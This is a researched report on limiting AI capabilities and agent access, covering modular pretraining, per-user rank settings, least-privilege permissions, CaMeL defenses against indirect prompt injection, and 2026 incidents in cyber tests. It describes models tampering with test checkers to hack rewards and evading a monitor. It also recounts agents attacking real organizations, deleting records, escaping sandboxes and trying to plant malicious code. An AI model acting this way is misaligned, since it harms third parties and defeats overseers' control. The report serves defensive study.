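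GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once. GRAM's ratio for virology fell from 0.99 with only the virology module on to 0.95 with all four on, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78. General performance fell from 0.96 to 0.90 with GRAM and from 0.95 to 0.76 with LoRA. This matters for any service that gives different users different combinations of subjects. Neither method trained with all its modules on, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* does not clearly explain why GRAM's performance fell less.

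GRAM also did better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabeled text as general text, so their shared weights learned the dual-use subjects. GRAM ran and updated every module on unlabeled text, relying on absorption to concentrate each subject in the right module. With the modules off, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

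This is GRAM's most useful result, since nobody can label a web-scale collection completely. But fine-tuning raised GRAM's ratio to 0.76 and left the other two almost unchanged, so the gap shrank from 0.25 to 0.09. The missing labels were also random, so every kind of virology text still had some labeled examples. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as missing virology in patents or forum posts, and absorption may work less well on text that doesn't resemble any labeled example. The researchers list this as a question for future work.

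### Results at larger sizes

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to five billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. They kept virology on and switched the other three subjects off. GRAM's average ratio on those three fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and the ratio for filtering fell from 0.67 to 0.42. With both methods, larger models fell further behind a baseline of the same size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a similar trend for filtering, though it measures the effect differently.

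This is encouraging, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The five-billion-parameter model, with a ratio of 0.42, outperformed the 50-million-parameter model, with a ratio of 0.70, on those subjects. The risk of misuse depends more on what a user can get from the model than on how it compares with an unrestricted version.

Resistance to fine-tuning seemed to improve even more with model size, though partly because the attacker had relatively less data to work with. After the attack, GRAM's ratio was 1.09 in the smallest model, meaning the removed subjects had come back completely, and 0.45 in the largest. The attacker always had half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of what the smallest baseline had seen on each subject but only about 0.2% of what the largest had seen. A test in which the attacker's data grew with the model would be more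 informative.

At five billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on virology, the kept subject, jumped to 1.51, which is clearly off the trend. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined batches at that size, which made the modules learn more effectively. They had not lowered the auxiliary factor to compensate. They also trained each of the two largest models only once, so chance could have affected those results more.

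### Entangled knowledge

GRAM's ratio varied widely among the removed subjects. At 800 million parameters, with only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The average is 0.49, but without Lisp it would be about 0.70. LoRA showed the same pattern, so the differences probably come from the subjects rather than from GRAM. Lisp has an unusual syntax that a model can't easily learn from other languages. Cybersecurity papers build on programming and computer science, which the core learns from general text.

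The problem of entangled knowledge is worst for the subjects that developers most want to restrict. Cloud and colleagues observe that knowing biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. They hope gradient routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

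Switching off the virology module might not stop the model from answering the question about viral surface proteins, because a core trained on immunology textbooks may have learned a good deal about which features antibodies recognize. If the developer also moved immunology into a module, the model would become less useful to doctors and students. GRAM also labels whole collections of papers, so the virology module contains routine vaccine research along with anything dangerous. These labels are much coarser than Wybitul's categories, and an approved virologist gets access to everything in the module.

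Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) propose a related method in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They argue that a separate module for every source is impractical when there are millions of sources, so they assign each source its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and could switch off the neurons for any one article. The model then lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also contained.

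That result suits an author who wants a single text removed, but not a developer who wants to restrict virology, because the most important facts about a virus appear in many articles. Ghosal and colleagues can also treat a group of texts as one source, as they did to remove the Harry Potter books. To do the same for virology, a developer would again have to find and label the relevant text.

### From a base model to a product

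GRAM's main results all measure loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on tasks, but nobody has tested whether a GRAM model with a module off fails at the tasks that worry developers, such as planning an experiment or writing an exploit. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models more directly, with questions about dual-use biology.

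As with filtered models, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A reader of the post by Roland and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning or work out missing facts for themselves. The reply was that it would, because the developer of a hosted model can monitor prompts, and because supplying a whole field of virology would take a lot of text. This answer is fair for a hosted model but weaker against the user Bogen and colleagues describe, who already has the recipe.

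The researchers tested models straight after their initial training on text. Commercial models then go through post-training, in which developers teach them to follow instructions and behave well. Post-training changes the weights, which could strengthen or blur the separation between the core and the modules. Nobody has yet shown how to post-train a GRAM model.

Gradient routing itself can work during post-training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score without doing the intended task. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by tampering with the test that checked its answer. A monitor recognized only one kind of tampering. When the researchers penalized whatever the monitor caught, the model learned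 another kind and used it on about 26% of puzzles. When they instead sent the learning from flagged attempts to a removable module and then deleted that module, tampering of every kind fell to nearly zero. But they added their modules at the start of post-training, so the experiment does not show whether modules from the initial training would stay separate.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any production model and says it is not sure it ever will. The training procedure would add complexity to an already difficult process, and the largest model tested is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

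GRAM might be more useful for open-weight models, where a developer can't rely on classifiers or identity checks. The developer could delete the dual-use modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as one promising way to make open-weight models safer. But this use depends most on how well GRAM withstands a larger attack, which hasn't been tested.

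## Separate capability settings for each user of one model

GRAM's modules are either on or off, and the developer has to choose their subjects before training. A newer approach takes an existing model and turns parts of it down by degrees, with different settings for each user. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) calls this capability-gated deployment. These settings change the calculation inside the model, whereas the account tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly change the filters around it.

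The idea builds on least-privilege inference, which Rauba, Seputis and colleagues proposed in *No More, No Less* (January 2026). They object that a filter leaves the model's full capability running behind it. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, and the filter has to catch it. They would rather run each request with no more internal computation than it needs. In their design, a monitor gathers information about the request, an allocator chooses a level, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model.

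### Turning down a matrix

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are tables of weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The possible outputs all lie on a line if the rank is 1, and they fill a plane if it is 2.

The technique for adjusting rank comes from *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025). It replaces a matrix W with the product of two matrices, B and A. At level r, the model uses only the first r columns of B and the first r rows of A:

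W_r = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_r a_r,

where bᵢ is column i of B and aᵢ is row i of A. In the simplest case, A and B are both the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. If the input is (3, 5), the output is (3, 5) at level 2, (3, 0) at level 1 and (0, 0) at level 0.

Each level keeps all the terms of the level below and adds more, so lowering the level can only shrink the range of possible outputs. At level 1 in the example, the second number is 0 for every input. The change is also reversible, because the omitted terms stay in memory and the model can use them again for the next request.

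Rauba and van der Schaar wanted to save computing power, and in one case they halved it while losing five percentage points of accuracy. Simply cutting terms from a finished model ruins it, so the developer has to train it further. Each training step runs the model at the full level and at a randomly chosen lower one, which takes up to about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

Rauba and colleagues tried the technique on models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. One task was to determine whether a string of letters contained a given shorter string. When cut to about 6% of full rank, one model kept 78% of its accuracy on this task and another kept 97%, so the same cut can restrict one model and hardly affect another.

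Their allocator raised the level whenever the model was uncertain of its answer. This saves computation on easy requests, but it doesn't control access, since an attacker's difficult question would also get a higher level. Vanagas and colleagues instead give each user a fixed setting, which the system looks up by the user's identity.

### Combining restrictions

A setting is a list of levels, one for each adjustable matrix. The meet of two settings takes the lower level at each matrix, and the join takes the higher one. Because every pair of settings has a meet and a join, the settings form a lattice, a structure that Dorothy Denning applied to computer security in 1976.

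Suppose a model has two adjustable matrices, P and Q, each with levels 0, 1 and 2. There are nine settings, and (2, 2) is the full model. The developer finds that (0, 2) suppresses virology and (2, 1) suppresses cybersecurity. A user barred from both subjects gets the meet of these settings, (0, 1), which takes the lower level for each matrix.

The join matters when users share answers. Suppose that (2, 0) also suppresses virology, and that the developer gives Ana (0, 2) and Ben (2, 0). They want to know which features of a virus's surface proteins antibodies recognize. Ana's model can't identify the right protein, which depends on P, and Ben's can't find the protein's features, which depends on Q. But Ben can get the protein's name from his model and pass it to Ana, whose model can then find the features. The join of their settings is (2, 2), the full model, even though the developer barred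 both of them from virology.

Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a restriction to hold at the join of any group that might cooperate. This standard is cautious because they prove that a group can do at least as well as its best member, but not that people exchanging text can always match a model running at the join.

In the example, the developer could avoid the problem by giving everyone barred from virology the same restriction, (0, 2), and adding any other restrictions to it. Their join would then stay at level 0 at P, no matter how these users pooled their answers.

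### What the theorem guarantees

The main security result concerns a user under several restrictions. If c and c′ are two settings and c ∧ c′ is their meet, then on a restricted subject

accuracy(c ∧ c′) ≤ the smaller of accuracy(c) and accuracy(c′).

If one restriction makes virology unavailable, adding a cybersecurity restriction can't make it available again. This follows from the assumption that lowering levels never raises accuracy. The meet of the two settings is at or below both, so the model can't be more accurate at the meet than at either setting.

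The mathematics of rank doesn't guarantee that lowering a matrix's rank will make a model less accurate, because a smaller range of outputs may exclude wrong answers as well as right ones. *The Truth is in There* (2023) had already found that reducing the rank of some matrices improves a model at first and harms it only when the rank is reduced further. When Vanagas and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 percentage points.

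The theorem can still hold despite this, because it requires the assumption only when comparing a combined setting with the settings it combines. On held-out questions, the combined setting suppressed a subject less than the single restriction did in 35 of 180 comparisons. The largest loss of suppression was 2.4 points, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The guarantee therefore holds approximately for the settings the researchers tested. A developer with another model would have to measure the allowance again.

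### Why usefulness has no such guarantee

Two restrictions that don't reduce a model's accuracy separately can greatly reduce it together. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option it scores highest. The right option leads by 1.0, and each restriction reduces that lead by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer is still right, but both together bring it to −0.2, which makes the answer wrong. If every question were like this, each restriction alone would leave accuracy unchanged, while the two together would reduce it to zero. Testing the restrictions separately therefore can't put a useful limit on how much accuracy is lost by combining them.

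This happened in practice, though the effect was small in Qwen3-1.7B. That model answered the same 92 questions on related subjects correctly under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, but got three of them wrong with both in force. The effect was much larger in SmolLM2-1.7B. No single restriction changed its score on unrelated subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1.

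A developer can reduce this damage by searching for a setting that meets all of a user's restrictions at once. Every combination of separately chosen restrictions exceeded the researchers' limit on damage to fluency, but a joint search found settings that stayed within it. The developer must run a new search for each combination of subjects.

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) proves that the more useful a model's internal representation of data is, the more unintended information it must reveal, whatever the training method. Rauba and colleagues cite this result as a possible limit on their approach, but the proof concerns representations rather than a chatbot's answers, so it doesn't settle whether the limit applies.

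Users may not notice the damage, as with the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Fable. Rauba and colleagues warn that the technique could enable hidden censorship or discriminatory tiers of service, and they recommend pairing it with transparency.

### Searching for settings

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers with three adjustable matrices each, or 84 in total. With ten levels per matrix, there are 10⁸⁴ possible settings. Vanagas and colleagues used the model's gradients to estimate how each level of each matrix would affect its answers. They then measured the most promising changes and built combinations from the best ones.

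The researchers used WMDP's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions for the restricted subjects. The search rewarded lower scores only down to 25%, the score from guessing, because a model has to recognize the right answers to score consistently below that. It penalized losses of more than one point on related subjects, represented by college biology, chemistry and computer science. To protect fluency, the researchers let perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rise by at most 10%.

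With so many settings to choose from, some will look good by luck. The researchers therefore split every set of questions in half, searched for settings using one half, and checked the results on the other half only once, at the end. The table shows how much each restriction lowered accuracy on the subject it targeted.

| Model and restricted subject | Drop on search questions (points) | Drop on fresh questions (points) |
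|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, biology | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (a gain) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, biology | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, chemistry | 7.4 | −4.1 (a gain) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, cybersecurity | 7.9 | 2.5 |

At least a third of the apparent effect disappeared in every case, and two of the six restrictions made the model better at the subject they were meant to suppress. The restrictions that worked had only small effects, such as on fresh biology questions, where Qwen3 scored about 65% without restrictions and 61% with the biology restriction. Under the theorem, an unavailable subject stays unavailable when the developer adds restrictions, but none of these settings made a subject unavailable.

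The restrictions were also poorly targeted. The next table shows all of Qwen3's losses on fresh questions, in percentage points. Negative numbers are gains.

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
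| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12% |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37% |

The cybersecurity restriction lowered biology as much as the biology restriction did, while cybersecurity itself improved slightly. The fresh half contained only about 200 chemistry questions, so differences of a point or two in chemistry could be due to chance. Still, the figures give little evidence that a developer could use these settings to restrict one subject without affecting related ones. They also make the security result less impressive. Combined restrictions tended to suppress subjects more than single ones did, but they also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so part of the extra suppression may be general damage.

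Rauba and colleagues earlier suppressed chemistry and biology in a smaller model and called their evidence for selective control overwhelming. The newer results are a reason to be more cautious about that claim.

The held-out questions overturned other findings too. On the search questions, all three restrictions seemed to improve Qwen3's scores on related subjects, by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but on the held-out questions all three lowered them. The researchers had also predicted that combining restrictions would expose any that merely hid knowledge. The correlation they were looking for was 0.88 on the search questions but −0.39 on the held-out ones. They reported that the prediction had failed, which makes the rest of the study more credible. These reversals are a reason for caution about any study that chooses its settings and reports its results on the same questions.

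Cybersecurity was the hardest subject to suppress in Qwen3, as it was for GRAM, and no setting the researchers found for it met the perplexity limit. This was partly because Qwen3 answered fewer cybersecurity questions correctly to begin with. When the researchers compared only questions that the unrestricted model got right, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy.

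### Removed or hidden

Vanagas and colleagues tested whether the settings removed knowledge or only hid it by training a linear probe to read the right answer from the model's activations. If the model's answers get worse but the probe still works as well as before, the knowledge is only hidden. On fresh questions, the gap between the model's performance and the probe's was at most 13% of what a pure output filter would produce. The small amount of knowledge that the restrictions suppressed therefore seems to be gone from the model's computation, at least as far as a simple probe can detect. But most of the knowledge was never suppressed, and the probe could still read it in the final layer.

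Rauba and colleagues saw a clearer effect on a task about matching brackets. At high rank, a probe could still find the answer inside a model told not to answer. At very low rank, the probe did little better than chance, but the model could no longer do the task either.

### Cost, and which attackers the settings stop

The method takes little compute for models of this size. Reproducing the results for one model takes about 45 hours on single graphics processors, 23 of them for the extra training and most of the rest for the searches. The developer then stores one set of weights for all users and a short list of levels for each user. Nobody has shown how much compute the method would need, or how well it would work, on a model hundreds of times larger.

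Vanagas and colleagues claim protection only against users who have query access, whose identity the system knows, and who can't change their own setting. Even for these users, the guarantees concern average accuracy over a set of questions. A malicious user may need only one answer, and a restriction that lowers the average by four points may leave that answer intact. The researchers leave open how to guarantee worst-case performance and how well the settings would withstand someone who keeps adapting their prompts.

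The settings don't protect against someone who can change the weights, so the developer would have to withhold fine-tuning from restricted users. As with GRAM, someone who holds a complete copy of the model can switch everything back on.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of least-privilege inference and proposes a design for published weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run the public version. Approved users also get a secret key, which unlocks further capabilities by specifying how to rearrange about 5% of the weights. In one test, a model with 180 million parameters memorized 400 invented biographies that only the key could unlock. An attacker who fine-tuned the public version on half of them recovered none of the rest. In a similar test of unlearning, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts they had left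 out of the fine-tuning. An attacker with 90% of the key or less could do almost nothing with it.

The result is promising for open weights, but El Feghali and colleagues tried only three kinds of attack on small models and offer no cryptographic proof. Training also left statistical traces that partly reveal which weights the key moves. An approved user could also share the key, and the developer could not then cancel it for copies that people have already downloaded.

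## Limiting what agents can reach: tools, permissions and isolation

On its own, a language model only produces text. To pay a bill or delete a file, it needs a program that turns its written requests, called tool calls, into actions. When the model writes a request to send $500 to a supplier, that program can pass the request to the bank or refuse it. A developer can therefore limit an agent by deciding which tools exist and what each one accepts, without changing the model or judging its answers.

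The harm an agent can do depends largely on what it can reach. Network access lets it contact other people's computers, and file access lets it read secrets or destroy work. Credentials let it act in someone's name, a payment tool lets it spend money, and permission to run code lets it make additional tools. An agent that can read private files can leak them only if it can also send something out. The same weights can therefore be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, Mythos can only return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. In a UK government test in July 2026, Mythos 5 had open internet access and acted against real people and organizations.

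### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to read the invoices that suppliers send by email and pay them. Under least privilege, it would get roughly these permissions:

| Connection | What the agent needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Email | To read messages in the invoices folder | The rest of the mailbox; sending, forwarding or deleting messages |
| Files | To read purchase orders and the list of approved suppliers | Changing either of them; any other folder |
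| Money | To pay suppliers on the list, up to a set amount | Adding suppliers, changing their bank details, or paying more without approval |
| Credentials | Short-lived keys that work only for these actions | Account passwords or an employee's own login |
| Network | The email service, the bank and the model's API | Every other address |
| Running code | Nothing | A command line; installing software |

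The last column is easy to neglect. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents, has a simulated bank with 11 tools, one of which changes the account password. An invoice agent doesn't need that tool, but a developer who connects the agent to the whole bank would give it access anyway.

Several standard controls enforce such a table. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that any damage stays inside. It can contact only the few network addresses on an allow-list. The keys to the mailbox and the bank stay outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds them to permitted requests, so the agent can't read or copy them. Each key expires soon and permits little, which limits the harm if it leaks. A person approves any payment above the limit. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment order itself, because a misled agent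 may describe the payment wrongly.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

The invoice agent has to read text from strangers, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions into an email, web page or document in the hope that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. The permissions above limit the damage, because the agent can't pay an account outside the supplier list even if an email persuades it to try. But a dishonest supplier on the list could still try to trick it into overpaying.

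Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or filter the text before the model reads it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defenses generally rely on what a model has learned to do, and so give no firm guarantee.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates the part of the system that makes decisions from the part that reads untrusted text. It uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the emails. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, which for one invoice might look like this:

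```
email  = find_email("latest invoice from Acme")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", email)
send_money(recipient=suppliers["Acme"], amount=amount)
```

The quarantined model reads the email and returns the total, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and keeps the total in a variable that the privileged model never receives. The program has control-flow integrity, meaning that an instruction in the email can't add a fourth line to it, because the privileged model finished writing it before the quarantined model read the email.

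The email can still change the amount. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of a rule for payments:

call(send_money) ⇒ ¬(tainted(recipient) ∨ tainted(amount)).

When the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. To apply such rules, Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted: text that the privileged model wrote into the plan, details from the user's request, the output of outside tools, and the output of the quarantined model. A value calculated from several others takes the rank of the least trusted one. For example, if the program adds a shipping fee from an email to a price the user typed, the total is untrusted.

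Applied strictly, this rule would block the invoice program, because the amount comes from the email. The company could ask a person to confirm each payment, or it could take the amount from its own purchase order and use the email only to check that the two match. With the second option, a hostile email could at worst block a payment or trigger one that matches a real order. Choosing between these options requires knowledge of the business, which CaMeL can't supply.

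### What CaMeL stops and which tasks it loses

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent assigns work to specialized agents, then ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their own extension of the design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
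| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL protects each agent separately, but an agent treats a message from another agent as its user's instructions, even if part of the message came from an outside source. All the attacks that still succeeded against ordinary CaMeL depended on this. The extension, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data separately, and the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions.

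CaMeL made a large difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. It could still help those two models, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their attempts had some success against every leading model. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their results cover only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

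This protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing any data. In some cases, one agent requested data on a particular period from another, received data on a nearby period, and continued without detecting the mismatch.

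Older benchmarks miss much of this loss of usefulness, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. In the rest, the agent can follow a fixed plan, such as reading a bill from a file and then paying it. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning, such as a purchase during which the shop emails a verification code. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defense completed 53%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that result means little because CaMeL didn't complete any tasks.

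These tasks were designed as a worst case, and the four models are old. Routine invoices suit CaMeL well. But if a supplier emailed instructions to download the bill from a customer portal, the three-line program would fail unless the privileged model had written it to handle that case.

### Checking each action as it happens

Some newer systems let the agent change its plan as it works, and they check each action just before it happens. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which data each proposed action is based on and checks this against written rules. If a user wants to reorder a shirt and the agent tries to buy a product it found in an advertisement, the software blocks the purchase, shows the agent which rule it broke, and directs it to the user's order history. On AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed more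 tasks than it did without a defense. Across four benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

However, the researchers fitted the rules to each task, using a language model to draft them and checking the drafts by hand. A company has to write its rules before it knows what users will ask, so it would probably get worse results.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks where the data in each tool call came from and whether the user's request authorizes the call's effect. On eight benchmarks, the system had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. But the tested version can restore an action that one of its checks would have blocked, so the paper's full security proof does not cover that version.

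CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs. If the company requires approval for payments and some path through the plan skips that approval, the checker reports the path and the privileged model can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the payment, after running the earlier steps. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Rules about actions work best when each tool has a clear meaning. A payment tool always sends money, but an agent that operates a computer through the screen only clicks at certain coordinates, and the same click could log in or delete a file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks.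 On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected system succeeded on 28% at the first attempt and 57% within five. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens. Hostile content on the screen could still push the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, and the extra checks tested in the paper did not reliably prevent this.

### The testing incidents of 2026

The security tests mentioned earlier, in which Claude models attacked real systems, are the best evidence of what capable agents may do without such limits. With the cyber safeguards off, the testers depended mainly on isolation.

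Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the accidental internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organization. In the most serious, a model reached a production database containing several hundred rows of real data. The model also deleted records, according to a later assessment by Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had contacted two of the organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

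The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. The model had made its own task impossible and tried to abandon it, but a second configuration error stopped the command from working. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that the model tried to give up seven more times. It also got into an outsider's system, changed that system's settings and read one person's private information. An agent therefore needs a working way to stop as well as limits on what it can reach.

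The UK AISI gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and the testers wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents used the internet access they had been given and did not break out of the sandbox. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

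These two failures call for different remedies. A check before each run would have caught Anthropic's error, because the environment was not what the testers had intended, but it would not have caught AISI's, because the permission itself was too broad. If the agents only needed to download tools, an allow-list of download sites would have been enough, though it would have made the test less realistic. Poor communication may have contributed to both failures. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions ambiguities in how each side expected AISI's tests with internet access to run.

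A sandbox can also fail even when it is configured correctly. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alspach reports that OpenAI later said its models had compromised four services in all.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its cyber tests, then resumed them under new rules that it also asks outside testers to follow. By default, the test environment has no internet access and can reach only the model's API, with the keys kept outside. Someone verifies these settings before each test. The testers also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around its limits.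 The prompt forbids actions such as accessing the internet, instead of telling the model that they are impossible.

For its internal tests, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

AISI now requires a justification for granting internet access, which had been the default in its cyber tests. It is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

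Some practitioners want stronger isolation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at Accenture, told Alspach that testers need a true air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. An air gap may suit some tests, but an invoice agent can't work behind one because it has to reach a mailbox and a bank.

### How far these limits can be trusted

Anthropic's follow-up investigation supports using limits that work regardless of a model's knowledge or goals. In July, the company wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong, and again blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

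Monitoring depends more on the model than blocking a network connection does, since the block holds however the model reasons. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Better-behaved models reduce the need for such limits but do not remove it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior outside a simulation.

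Configuration errors are the most obvious weakness, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. When it checked recent internal tests, it found other sandbox errors that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

Users can also defeat the design by granting too many permissions. Narrow permissions are hard to get right, even for software built to set them. Progent, a system that adjusts an agent's permissions during a task, blocked almost every useful tool in the later stages of long AgentDyn tasks. In the same experiments, agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that the researchers told them not to. A busy user might also tell the agent not to ask, or approve every request without reading it, and the approval step would then offer no protection.

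These controls work best against outsiders who try to hijack an agent through the text it reads, and against agents that overreach on their own. They protect less against the person in charge of the agent. Summers and colleagues state that their system treats users as trusted and so does not address jailbreaks. Someone who has the model's weights can connect it to any tools.

These controls also don't restrict harmful advice. If someone asks which features of a viral surface protein antibodies recognize, the model can answer in text without using any tools, so an allow-list has nothing to block. The user can then carry out any further steps without the agent. For such questions, a developer still has to rely on classifiers, vetting or changes to the model itself.
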